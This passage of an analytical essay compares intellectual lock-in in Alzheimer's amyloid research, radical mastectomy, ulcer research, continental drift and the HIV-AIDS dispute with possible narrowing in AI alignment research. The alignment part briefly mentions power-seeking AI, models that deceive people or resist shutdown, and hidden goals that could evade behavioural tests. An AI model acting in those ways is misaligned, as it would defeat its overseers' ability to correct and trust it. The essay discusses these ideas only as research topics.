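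Very little of the hypothesis rested on Lesné's paper, which appeared 14 years after Hardy and a colleague proposed it and had no bearing on the genetic evidence. Hardy says that nobody replicated the paper's result and that he didn't cite it in his own review of the evidence. He estimates the damage at several million dollars and some laboratories' lost time. Piller and Hardy disagree about how many of the other suspect papers were about amyloid. But Greenberg's citation study of a different amyloid claim showed that a field can become overconfident without fraud.

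### What the amyloid drugs achieved

Between 2000 and 2021, almost every anti-amyloid drug failed in trials. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless approved one, aducanumab, because brain scans showed that it lowered amyloid. The agency accepted this as a stand-in for benefit to patients, so its test of the drug relied on the amyloid hypothesis. Its advisers had almost unanimously recommended against approval. The drug has since left the market.

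Two later antibodies did slow patients' decline. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,795 people with early disease to lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, scores on an 18-point scale of impairment had worsened by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with the placebo, so the decline was about 27 per cent smaller with the drug. If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab were as impaired after 18 months as the others were after about 13. Scans showed brain swelling or fluid in 12.6 per cent of those who took lecanemab.

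The donanemab trial had 1,736 participants and lasted 76 weeks. According to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, patients on the drug did 0.70 points better on the same 18-point scale. On the trial's main measure, a 144-point scale, they lost 10.19 points and the placebo group lost 13.11. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used*, a critique from 2025, points out that this 2.92-point gap fell short of the trial's own threshold for a meaningful change, which was 5 points for people with mild cognitive impairment and 9 for those with mild dementia. Such thresholds describe change in an individual patient, so they are an imperfect test of an average difference between groups, but the benefit was clearly small.

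In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an analysis of 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* describes the effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity as "absent or trivial". The reviewers advised scientists to work on other mechanisms.

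Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the Cochrane review. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs now in use. De Strooper said that averaging failures with successes will always make the successes look weaker. In *Beyond the Cochrane review* (2026), Bernath, Brosch and colleagues add that several early antibodies mostly bound single molecules of amyloid and didn't clear plaques. If so, their failure is poor evidence about whether clearing plaques helps. In *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (2026), Selkoe, Tansey, van Dyck and many others ask Cochrane's editors for a response or correction.

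The critics are right about the pooling, but leaving out the failed drugs doesn't make the benefit large. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at UCL, told reporters that the gains in individual trials amounted to about 2 per cent of the range of the tests. A patient deciding whether to take lecanemab should look at the lecanemab trial, but anyone judging whether the field invested wisely has to count the failures too, because they used money and volunteers that could have gone to other ideas.

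The amyloid hypothesis has not yet had its best test. Amyloid starts to build up decades before symptoms, so the antibodies may be given too late to help much. Bernath and colleagues cite early data from a small group of people with inherited Alzheimer's, who took another antibody, gantenerumab, for an average of eight years and may have developed symptoms later than expected. Several trials are now treating people who have amyloid but no symptoms. If the treatment clears the amyloid and people still develop dementia at the usual rate, supporters of the hypothesis can no longer argue that treatment came too late.

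### What happened to the rivals

Researchers also tested Itzhaki's idea in patients. In January 2018, 27 years after her first finding, a team led by D. P. Devanand at Columbia University began recruiting people with early Alzheimer's and antibodies to herpes simplex. *Valacyclovir Treatment of Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that 60 of them took an antiviral drug and 60 took a placebo. After 78 weeks, scores on a 70-point cognitive test had worsened by 10.86 points with the drug and 6.92 with the placebo.

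Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Antiviral Treatment Fails to Slow Early-Stage Alzheimer's* calls this the first clinical trial of the theory and notes that no controlled trial has yet tested whether years of antiviral treatment could prevent the disease. Itzhaki's supporters can therefore argue, as amyloid researchers do, that treatment came too late. Some encouraging evidence about prevention comes from Wales, where eligibility for a shingles vaccine depended on date of birth. *Charting the research frontier for viral infections, immunomodulation, and dementia* reports that vaccination there reduced new dementia diagnoses by about 20 per cent over seven years. But other vaccines seem to have similar effects, so the benefit may come from a general change in the immune system.

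The reviewers who doubted Itzhaki may have been right about herpes, but the field could have found out much sooner. Devanand's trial needed only about a fifteenth as many people as the lecanemab trial, and a positive or negative result would have been useful. On Kitcher's account, the first few researchers on a neglected approach contribute the most, but for a long time almost no one had the money to test the herpes hypothesis.

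Drugs based on other rival hypotheses have also disappointed. Bernath and colleagues list failed or unconvincing late-stage trials of drugs aimed at tau, cholesterol, inflammation and metabolism, and say that anti-amyloid antibodies are the only disease-modifying drugs to have slowed decline in late-stage trials. Alkon told Begley that the field would be 10 or 15 years ahead without amyloid's dominance. The trial results count against that claim but don't refute it, because amyloid drugs also failed for about two decades before any of them worked, and few of the alternatives have had as many attempts.

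Tau now looks more promising. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports interim results from a mid-stage trial of diranersen, which targets tau. After 96 weeks, patients on the most effective dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who had started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. The results still need confirmation, and Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, notes that higher doses unexpectedly did no better. Success would mean that amyloid wasn't the only target worth pursuing, but it wouldn't refute the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that amyloid sets off tau and tau then does much of the damage.

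Drug development has become much more varied. According to the Alzheimer's Association, amyloid's share of the drugs in trials fell from 33 per cent to about 20 per cent in ten years, while the shares for tau and inflammation each rose from 6 per cent to about 20 per cent. The total also grew by 35 per cent, to 158 drugs, which implies about 117 a decade ago. So the number of amyloid drugs fell from roughly 39 to 32, while the number of tau drugs rose from about 7 to 32. Most of the new variety came from adding projects, with only a small cut to amyloid. Extra money probably made this easier, since nobody had to close the leading programme to make room for others.

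### Where the narrowing came from

Recruitment explains little of this history. Neve and Robakis helped build the genetic case for amyloid, and Hardy says he arrived with no commitment to it. Neve later left Alzheimer's research, and one of Robakis's junior colleagues moved to a safer subject after watching what happened to his grant proposals. Such departures can make a field more uniform even if its newcomers hold varied views.

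Sceptics also proposed infection, inflammation, poor blood flow and the loss of connections between nerve cells as alternatives when the amyloid hypothesis was at its most dominant. They lacked the money to test these ideas properly, which funders could have provided by reserving some for rival hypotheses. The case therefore supports the third link in the argument about alignment, that funding and review keep a field narrow, but not the first two, which concern recruitment and the range of hypotheses people propose.

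The fourth link, that researchers miss something true or useful as a result, has partial support. The field was late to test several ideas, and Selkoe himself thinks this held it back, but none of them has yet produced a proven treatment. The genetics and the two antibody trials suggest that the amyloid hypothesis is at least partly right, but researchers could still have missed something by putting too much of their effort into it.

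## What do other cases of lock-in in medicine and science show?

Researchers still disagree about how much of the amyloid hypothesis is right, so it is hard to say how much harm its dominance did. In four older disputes, the main question is settled. Surgeons were wrong about radical mastectomy, most gastroenterologists were wrong about ulcers, and most American geologists were wrong about continental drift. The fourth dispute, over whether HIV causes AIDS, serves as a control because the majority was right and the best-known dissenter was wrong.

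### Radical mastectomy

In 1894 William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital, published his results with an operation for breast cancer that removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. Willy Meyer of New York reported similar work a month later. Some of their patients recovered completely, which no earlier treatment had achieved. According to *The Changing Face of Mastectomy*, this is why the operation quickly became standard.

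Halsted thought that breast cancer spread first into the tissue around the tumour and then to nearby lymph nodes, which trapped the cells for a time, and that it reached the rest of the body through the blood only later. If he was right, a surgeon who removed enough tissue early enough would cure the patient.

Halsted also set up a training programme that became the model for American surgical residencies, and several of his trainees later led surgery at other universities. This makes radical mastectomy the closest of the four cases to recruitment through one school. In *ASO Author Reflections*, a surgeon who trained in the late 1960s recalls that most colleagues "didn't think twice about the mutilation they had caused" and wanted to know whether the skin graft had taken and how many nodes they had found. They had been trained to measure those results, but not the patient's pain and disfigurement.

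But Halsted's trainees can't fully explain why the operation spread. British surgeons, who had trained elsewhere, used it too, as *John Wickham's New Surgery* describes. The operation cured some desperate patients and had a plausible theory behind it, so it would probably have spread anyway.

Many women died of widespread cancer even after surgeons had removed everything the theory required, which was evidence against the theory. Some surgeons responded by removing even more tissue, including the nodes behind the breastbone, but *Evolving Trends in Surgical Management of Breast Cancer* notes that this did not improve survival. Others tried less extensive surgery. David Patey left the larger of the two chest muscles in place, Robert McWhirter combined a simpler operation with radiotherapy, and George Crile argued for removing the breast alone. Their results couldn't settle the question because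 their patients might have had milder cancers than Halsted's.

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, suspected that breast cancer had often spread through the body before anyone found it, in which case a bigger operation would not help. In 1967 he became chairman of the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a clinical trials group founded ten years earlier. Its B-04 trial began in 1971 and randomly assigned two sets of women to different treatments.

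- 1,079 women had no sign of cancer in their armpit nodes when doctors examined them. They had a radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiation, or removal of the breast alone. Surgeons took out the nodes of women in the last group only if cancer later appeared there.
- 586 women had nodes that seemed cancerous. They had either a radical mastectomy or removal of the breast followed by radiation.

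Fisher's team published the final results in *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002). The table gives the death rate in each group relative to the rate among women who had the radical operation, so a figure of 1 means no difference.

| Women | Treatment | Relative death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes seemed clear | Breast removal and radiation | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
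| Nodes seemed clear | Breast removal alone | 1.03 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| Nodes seemed cancerous | Breast removal and radiation | 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.27 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the team acknowledged that it could not exclude a difference of a few percentage points.

The lymph nodes tested Halsted's theory more directly. *Conservative Axillary Surgery May Prevent Arm Lymphedema without Increasing Axillary Recurrence* reports that when surgeons removed nodes that had seemed clear, they found cancer in 44.6 per cent of the women. Because women were assigned to groups at random, a similar share of those who had only the breast removed must have kept cancerous nodes. Yet only 18.5 per cent of that group later needed an operation on their nodes, and the group as a whole survived about as well as the others. If cancer spread from the nodes to the rest of the body,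 leaving them in place should have killed many more women.

The trial began 77 years after Halsted's report, but modern randomised trials date only from the 1940s, so the avoidable delay was probably closer to two or three decades. Pressure from outside surgery helped to end it. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* credits the feminist politics of the time as well as Fisher's own hypothesis, and breast cancer activists campaigned against the operation. Patients had good reason to question a measure of success that ignored what the surgery did to them. In 1976 the NSABP began another trial, which showed that removing only the tumour and giving radiation worked as well as removing the breast.

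### Peptic ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, discovered that bacteria cause most peptic ulcers. The dates suggest that acceptance of their finding was delayed in a more ordinary way than the popular account of suppression implies. The essay *Publish or perish* says "Nobody believed them", and in the popular account Marshall had to swallow the bacteria to prove his point. Parts of this account are true.

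In 1980, most gastroenterologists blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid, perhaps brought on by stress, and thought that bacteria could not live in the stomach. They had good reason to focus on acid, because drugs that reduced it healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, which suggested that something else was involved.

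Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, sets out how the evidence accumulated.

- In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs.
- In 1982 he and Marshall studied 100 patients who were having their stomachs examined. All 13 who had duodenal ulcers, the kind just below the stomach, also had the bacterium. This was a correlation, and the two men acknowledged that it could not prove cause and effect.
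- In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and became ill within about a week. His stomach was infected, but he took an antibiotic before any ulcer could form, so the experiment bore on inflammation and left the question of ulcers open.
- Between 1985 and 1987 his team treated 100 patients who had both an ulcer and the infection. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of those whose bacteria had gone and 61 per cent of those who were still infected.

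The treatment study, published in 1988, was the first strong evidence about ulcers. The team assigned the drugs at random but compared patients by whether their infection had cleared, which weakened the comparison. In February 1994, after further trials by other researchers, an NIH panel recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients, about 12 years after the first systematic study and six after the treatment results. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

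Thagard describes the mid-1980s evidence that bacteria cause ulcers as "meager". Even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed when conference speakers claimed more than they had shown. Walter Peterson, one of the doubters, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". The Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting, but he found support that year among microbiologists, who, unlike many gastroenterologists, had no theory of ulcers to defend. Several who heard him at a workshop in Brussels went home and found the bacteria in their own patients.

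Some philosophers of science see an older case of lock-in in research on the same disease. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from 1,180 people, but he had used a stain poorly suited to detecting them. On this account, everyone read his study and abandoned the bacterial hypothesis for 30 years. Zollman used the episode as a real example of what happened to his simulated doctors, who all gave up on a better treatment after sharing a few unlucky results.

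Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether the bacterial hypothesis still had much support before Palmer's study. Of the 162 English-language papers they searched on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Meanwhile, surgeons had found that they could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid. The search leaves out work in other languages, but it shows that Palmer's paper was not the turning point, so Zollman's model loses its best-known historical example.

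Acceptance took 54 years if counted from 1940, when two American researchers saw spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and noted that a silver stain showed them best. However, doctors had no easy way to take samples from living stomachs until flexible endoscopes became common, and the bacterium is very hard to grow. Marshall and Warren's laboratory failed 34 times and succeeded on the next attempt only because an Easter holiday left the dish undisturbed for five days.

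John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, is a better example of someone held back by a closed field. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would take his pills and 50 would get the usual treatment. Science-Based Medicine reports that the authorities refused, and that a disciplinary committee fined him the next year. Doctors had reason to doubt him, because he had never identified a bacterium and his evidence was mostly testimonials. But a trial of 100 people would have been a cheap way to test his treatment, and it might have given the answer more than a decade earlier.

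### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations line up across the ocean. The same fossils are found on continents thousands of miles apart, and glaciers left traces in places that are now too warm for them. Most American geologists believed the continents had always been where they are. They explained the fossils by supposing that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and then sunk, though the only evidence for most of these strips was the fossils themselves.

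In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) disputes the usual textbook account that geologists rejected drift because Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents. By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that heat from radioactivity drove slow currents in the rock below the continents, carrying them along. Geologists read and cited him widely, and his explanation is close to the one they accept today, yet American opposition to drift continued. In a shorter account, *Continental Drift*, Oreskes traces this opposition to three commitments that American geologists already shared.

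1. They believed in keeping several working hypotheses in play and weighing the observations against each. Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and gone looking for support.
2. They had adopted a particular account of how the earth's crust floats on the denser material beneath it. On this account, high ground stands high because its rock is lighter, and the crust balances at the same depth everywhere. Two American scientists had used it to predict the effects on gravity across the United States very precisely. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than others, which the account did not allow.
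3. They interpreted the past by means of the present. For example, they inferred ancient climates from the kinds of animals found as fossils. If the continents had moved, the present arrangement was only one of many and might be a poor guide.

The first commitment is the most instructive for alignment. American geologists valued multiple hypotheses because they thought good science should be pluralistic, like a free society, yet they used that standard to dismiss the hypothesis that turned out to be right. A community can sincerely value open-mindedness and still reject an idea because its author argues in the wrong style. The rationalist community also values explicit rules for weighing evidence, and those rules may protect it from this mistake less than its members expect.

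Geologists had learned these standards before the debate began and had much to lose by giving them up. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at the University of Chicago, complained that geologists would have to "forget everything that has been learned in the last 70 ...", as Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000) reports. Despite this shared training, Reginald Daly, a professor at Harvard, defended drift and urged his colleagues to take it up.

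The historian Henry Frankel has a different explanation, which *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) presents favorably. Geologists mostly studied the rocks near where they lived and distrusted reports from people they didn't know. Much of the best evidence for continental drift lay in the Southern Hemisphere, where few North Americans worked. Drift's strongest supporters tended to have travelled between continents, and Americans who went to Antarctica often came to support it. If Frankel is right, the Americans were alike mainly in what they had seen, and fieldwork abroad would have helped more than recruiting people with different values. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

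The evidence that convinced geologists that the continents move came largely from people who weren't trying to settle the question. In the 1950s British geophysicists studying magnetism in old rocks found signs that the continents had moved. The US Navy, which wanted magnetic maps of the sea floor to help submarines navigate, was paying for nearly 90 per cent of academic oceanography. Its surveys revealed stripes of rock magnetised in alternating directions. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews explained that these stripes would form if molten rock rose at a ridge, hardened and moved away on both sides, recording each reversal of the earth's magnetic field. Scientists had confirmed this by 1966, and by 1970 nearly all geologists accepted that the continents move.

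That was 58 years after Wegener's first article but only seven after Vine and Matthews published theirs. Some prominent Americans held out into the 1970s. Soviet geologists were also among the fiercest opponents, and John Milsom, on his website, blames Vladimir Beloussov, who dominated Soviet geology and "tolerated no dissent". The American resistance is more relevant to alignment because it didn't depend on anyone having that kind of power.

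### Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began arguing in 1987 that HIV was harmless and that something else caused AIDS. He had a distinguished record and raised a scientific objection, that HIV did not meet Koch's postulates, the traditional test for whether a microbe causes a disease. The test includes showing that the microbe produces the disease in a new host. Marshall was trying to meet the same test when he drank his bacteria.

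Researchers answered the objection. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* points to infections in animals and to laboratory workers and dental patients who caught the virus by accident. By the late 1990s, combinations of drugs aimed at HIV were keeping patients alive, which is very hard to explain if the virus does nothing. Duesberg did not change his mind, even though virologists, epidemiologists and doctors running trials had reached the same conclusion by different methods, which made their agreement good evidence.

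In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, announced that his government would not provide the drug AZT because it was toxic. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, he had found these arguments in a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training. Duesberg later sat on Mbeki's advisory panel. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but it had no effect. The government restricted the use of the drug nevirapine, which its maker was offering free to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and obstructed a $72m international grant.

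In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) estimated how many deaths the policy caused. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, for example, about 320,000 people died. The team estimated that treatment could have reached 50 per cent of patients, but it reached only 23 per cent, so they attributed 27 per cent of the deaths, or 86,400, to the policy. Their total for the six years was about 334,000 deaths. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with infections that nevirapine would have prevented.

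The result depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. The total falls to 226,800 if coverage could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70 per cent. The assumption of 50 per cent seems cautious, since neighbouring Botswana reached 85 per cent. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports her estimate of 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007.

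It was reasonable for scientists to discuss Duesberg's claim, though answering him took some time. People died because a government acted on his view and withheld a treatment that already worked. The same distinction between discussing an idea and acting on it applies in alignment, where a funder can pay sceptics to test an unpopular idea without anyone dropping a safeguard because of it.

### How the cases compare

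| | Radical mastectomy | Peptic ulcers | Continental drift | HIV and AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority view** | Cancer spreads outwards, so remove as much tissue as possible | Excess acid causes ulcers | Continents stay where they are | HIV causes AIDS |
| **Main sources of agreement** | Early cures, a plausible theory, surgical training | Acid treatments that worked, poor tools for finding bacteria | Shared methods, familiarity with the same rocks | Several kinds of study with the same result |
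| **Contrary evidence** | Deaths after complete removal, no benefit from larger operations | Bacteria in stomach samples, relapse after treatment | Matching coasts, rocks and fossils | Claimed failure to meet Koch's postulates |
| **Time to change** | 77 years from Halsted's report to the trial | 12 years from the 1982 study to the NIH panel | 58 years from Wegener's article to near-total acceptance | None needed, as the majority was right |
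| **What brought change** | A randomised trial and pressure from patients | Laboratory culture, treatment trials, interest from microbiologists | Magnetic surveys paid for by the US Navy | Not applicable |

Recruitment through one school visibly played a part only in the mastectomy case, and even there other explanations are possible. In each of the three cases where the majority was wrong, its view had real successes. Halsted cured some patients, acid drugs healed ulcers, and the American account of the crust accurately predicted gravity measurements. These successes gave people good reason to be confident, but they stayed confident after the evidence no longer supported their view. Alignment researchers have had fewer successes of that kind. If they agree too much, the cause is more likely to be social, and these cases are weaker evidence of how long such agreement lasts.

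### Cases chosen by their outcome

The disputes over mastectomy, ulcers and continental drift are famous because the dissenters won. Anyone who learns about dissent from such cases will overestimate how often dissenters are right. Suppose that 1,000 scientists reject the majority view and 20 of them are correct. If historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 980 who were wrong, 75 per cent of the dissenters in history books will have been right, compared with 2 per cent of all dissenters. These numbers are invented, but the same bias affects any argument for dissent that relies on cases like Galileo's or Wegener's.

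Hindsight also affects how we judge dissenters. Science-Based Medicine compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor whose unorthodox treatment the site rejects. Both relied on testimonials, treated some patients for free, had trouble with regulators, found political allies and asked for a proper trial. Before anyone knew about *Helicobacter*, an official could not have told them apart by their behaviour or how badly the establishment treated them. Rejection by journals and committees is therefore poor evidence that a critic of alignment research is right.

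Even the choice of hero can depend on the outcome of a debate. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, lists people who proposed as early as 1596 that the continents had separated. Geologists in the 1960s retrospectively chose Wegener as the founder of their revolution, which turned the history into a story about a lone genius whom everyone else ignored.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because nobody knows to count a field that settled on a wrong answer and never escaped. Radomski and colleagues think that complete and premature rejection of a good theory is rare, because scientists usually split into camps and keep arguing. They name only three prominent examples: Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. That may be right, but in all three the truth eventually came out. The record can show how lock-in works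 and what has ended it, but not how common it is.

Alignment researchers may also struggle to get the kind of evidence that ended these disputes. Fisher could assign 1,665 women to different operations and count the deaths, and Marshall could check whether an ulcer had healed. Alignment researchers can run comparable experiments on present-day models, but not on the far more capable systems that worry them most. Geology is a more encouraging comparison. Nobody could run a trial on continents either, but Vine and Matthews worked out what pattern the sea floor should show if they were right, and other people's data confirmed it within three years. Alignment researchers could test rival theories in a similar way if the theories predicted different behaviour in systems that companies are building anyway.

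Alignment researchers may also have less time to correct a mistake. In medicine and geology, a mistaken theory could persist for decades while someone gathered better evidence, and the full results of Fisher's trial took 25 years. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years would need to notice a shared mistake much sooner than any of these fields did.

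## Has alignment research considered too few hypotheses?

To catch a shared mistake early, alignment researchers would first have to know which beliefs they share. Critics usually list three: that advanced AI will take whatever actions best serve a fixed goal, that it will arrive soon, and that making it safe is mainly a technical problem. If these beliefs have narrowed the field, either nobody proposed alternatives or hardly anyone worked on the ones that were proposed. The second happened in Alzheimer's research, which had plenty of rival ideas but too little money to test them. Evidence that alignment researchers disagree with one another therefore doesn't rule out the second possibility.

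### Who holds the assumptions, and who rejects them

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did the most to spread the picture of AI as a goal-maximiser. They argued that an agent with almost any goal can pursue it better with more money and computing power and less interference, so a capable AI would tend to seek power whatever its makers wanted. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. This picture of AI led to work at MIRI on idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model that would need unlimited computing power, and it also motivates many tests of whether AI models deceive people or resist shutdown.

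Nine of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field relied too heavily on abstract arguments. Alex Turner rejected Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI trained with rewards will inevitably come to pursue the reward itself. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that leading systems learn their abilities from huge amounts of data, so one that sought power might have learned to do so from humans. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists because they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

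The belief that advanced AI will arrive soon has had influential backers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the hypotheses his team at the foundation investigated: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The work included a report by Ajeya Cotra on when powerful AI might arrive. The team's job was to examine the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, which counts in the foundation's favour, though a funder with another outlook might have started from other hypotheses.

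Short timelines also influence which methods people choose. Cotra said she preferred quicker tests of models' behaviour to interpretability partly because "I don't think we necessarily have the time". But most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI within five years. Four interviewees also expected the first human-level AI to be quite different from the language models of the day, while seven expected roughly a larger version of them. AI has since advanced so quickly that expecting AGI soon is no longer limited to one community.

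The belief that the problem is mainly technical was more common in the field's past than it is now. Three interviewees thought the movement had long underestimated policy and public opinion. Holly Elmore suspected that people had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was work they already enjoyed. David Krueger thought the underlying problem was the world's failure to coordinate. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that can't follow social rules could destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on. Seven interviewees emphasised regulation and eight emphasised technical solutions. By 2025, nearly half of the field's full-time workers were in policy and other non-technical roles.

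*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this set of beliefs as a stereotype and lists many questions that divide people who supposedly belong to the same camp. But it also identifies real differences, including in values and academic culture, between alignment researchers and those who study AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as bias and discrimination. One of the most basic is that alignment researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers generally think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

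That belief is compatible with several accounts of what could go wrong. Seven interviewees broadly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. These counts are incomplete because not every subject came up in every interview. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality at around 5 per cent. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably leaves out some of the firmest believers in the founding views.

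### The critics and the replies

Some of the critics work in the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has complained that effective altruists working on AI in the Bay Area defer too much to one another and have tended to theorise when they could experiment. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they told him that they didn't know how to write such papers, that nobody wanted to, and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last answer is the most worrying, because people who talk only to colleagues are unlikely to hear ideas that the group hasn't already had.

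Some effective altruists describe a feedback loop in their own movement. People who find an AI takeover easy to imagine are the most likely to join. Once senior, they set research agendas and award grants, and newcomers learn to justify a project by saying which takeover scenario it would prevent. Someone who thinks the danger lies elsewhere may reject that question, and so never debate the answers.

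Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years, makes a related criticism from outside the movement. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) says that its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. If she is only half sure of the model, and the alternative gives 4 per cent, her overall estimate should be 32 per cent. But she can do this calculation only for alternatives she has thought of. Rao argues that people from another discipline or moral tradition may see something her model cannot represent.

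Rao's criticism is hard to test, because forecasters can include in their calculations any alternative that critics describe clearly enough. It also applies less well to some people in the field, such as Turner and Hadfield, who doubted that the takeover story was the right one to tell rather than adjusting a probability within it.

Defenders reply that many leading researchers never fully accepted the field's founding views. Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano agreed with only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, and some people took up safety work despite disliking MIRI's approach. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were already arguing that AI safety needed social scientists. This is good evidence that researchers don't all think alike, but weaker evidence that they have considered enough hypotheses, because someone who disagrees with much of a book may still spend a career on the questions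 it raised.

Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, makes a similar reply about forecasts. She describes those who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority, and notes that William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, was disappointed by the best-known book making that case. She says most people she knows in AI safety are working on concrete problems such as cybersecurity and export controls, but her evidence comes largely from her own circle. Two people can also disagree about the odds of a disaster while picturing the same one, so variety in forecasts doesn't guarantee variety in hypotheses.

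Concern about catastrophe is also common among AI researchers in general. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or higher. An earlier survey of 2,704 researchers, which worded the question differently, found a median estimate of 5 per cent. The worry has spread well beyond one movement, but the researchers may not have reached it independently, since most of them had probably heard the movement's arguments by then.

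### The rush into interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model computes inside, is a useful test case because so many people took it up at once. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder tries to rebuild that list as a weighted sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

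x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern and each w is its weight. Researchers train the autoencoder to keep the error small and almost all the weights at zero. If one pattern is active mainly when the text involves lying, for example, they can strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently.

Interpretability appeals to people who worry about hidden goals, because a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test. Hubinger thought that only interpretability could rule deception out. The field's worldview therefore probably helped make the approach popular, but not everyone who shared the worry drew the same conclusion. In the 2023–24 interviews, six people named interpretability as a promising direction and two spoke against it. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more of the effort to go into testing behaviour. Cotra thought such tests could provide up to 85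 per cent of what was needed, while people's hope that interpretability would provide all of it depended on breakthroughs that hadn't happened yet.

Hendrycks called the later surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more ordinary reasons in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Small public models also suffice for much of this research, so a student can start without access to a company's systems. A worldview, funders' preferences and ease of entry would each attract many researchers, so the number of researchers alone doesn't show which was responsible.

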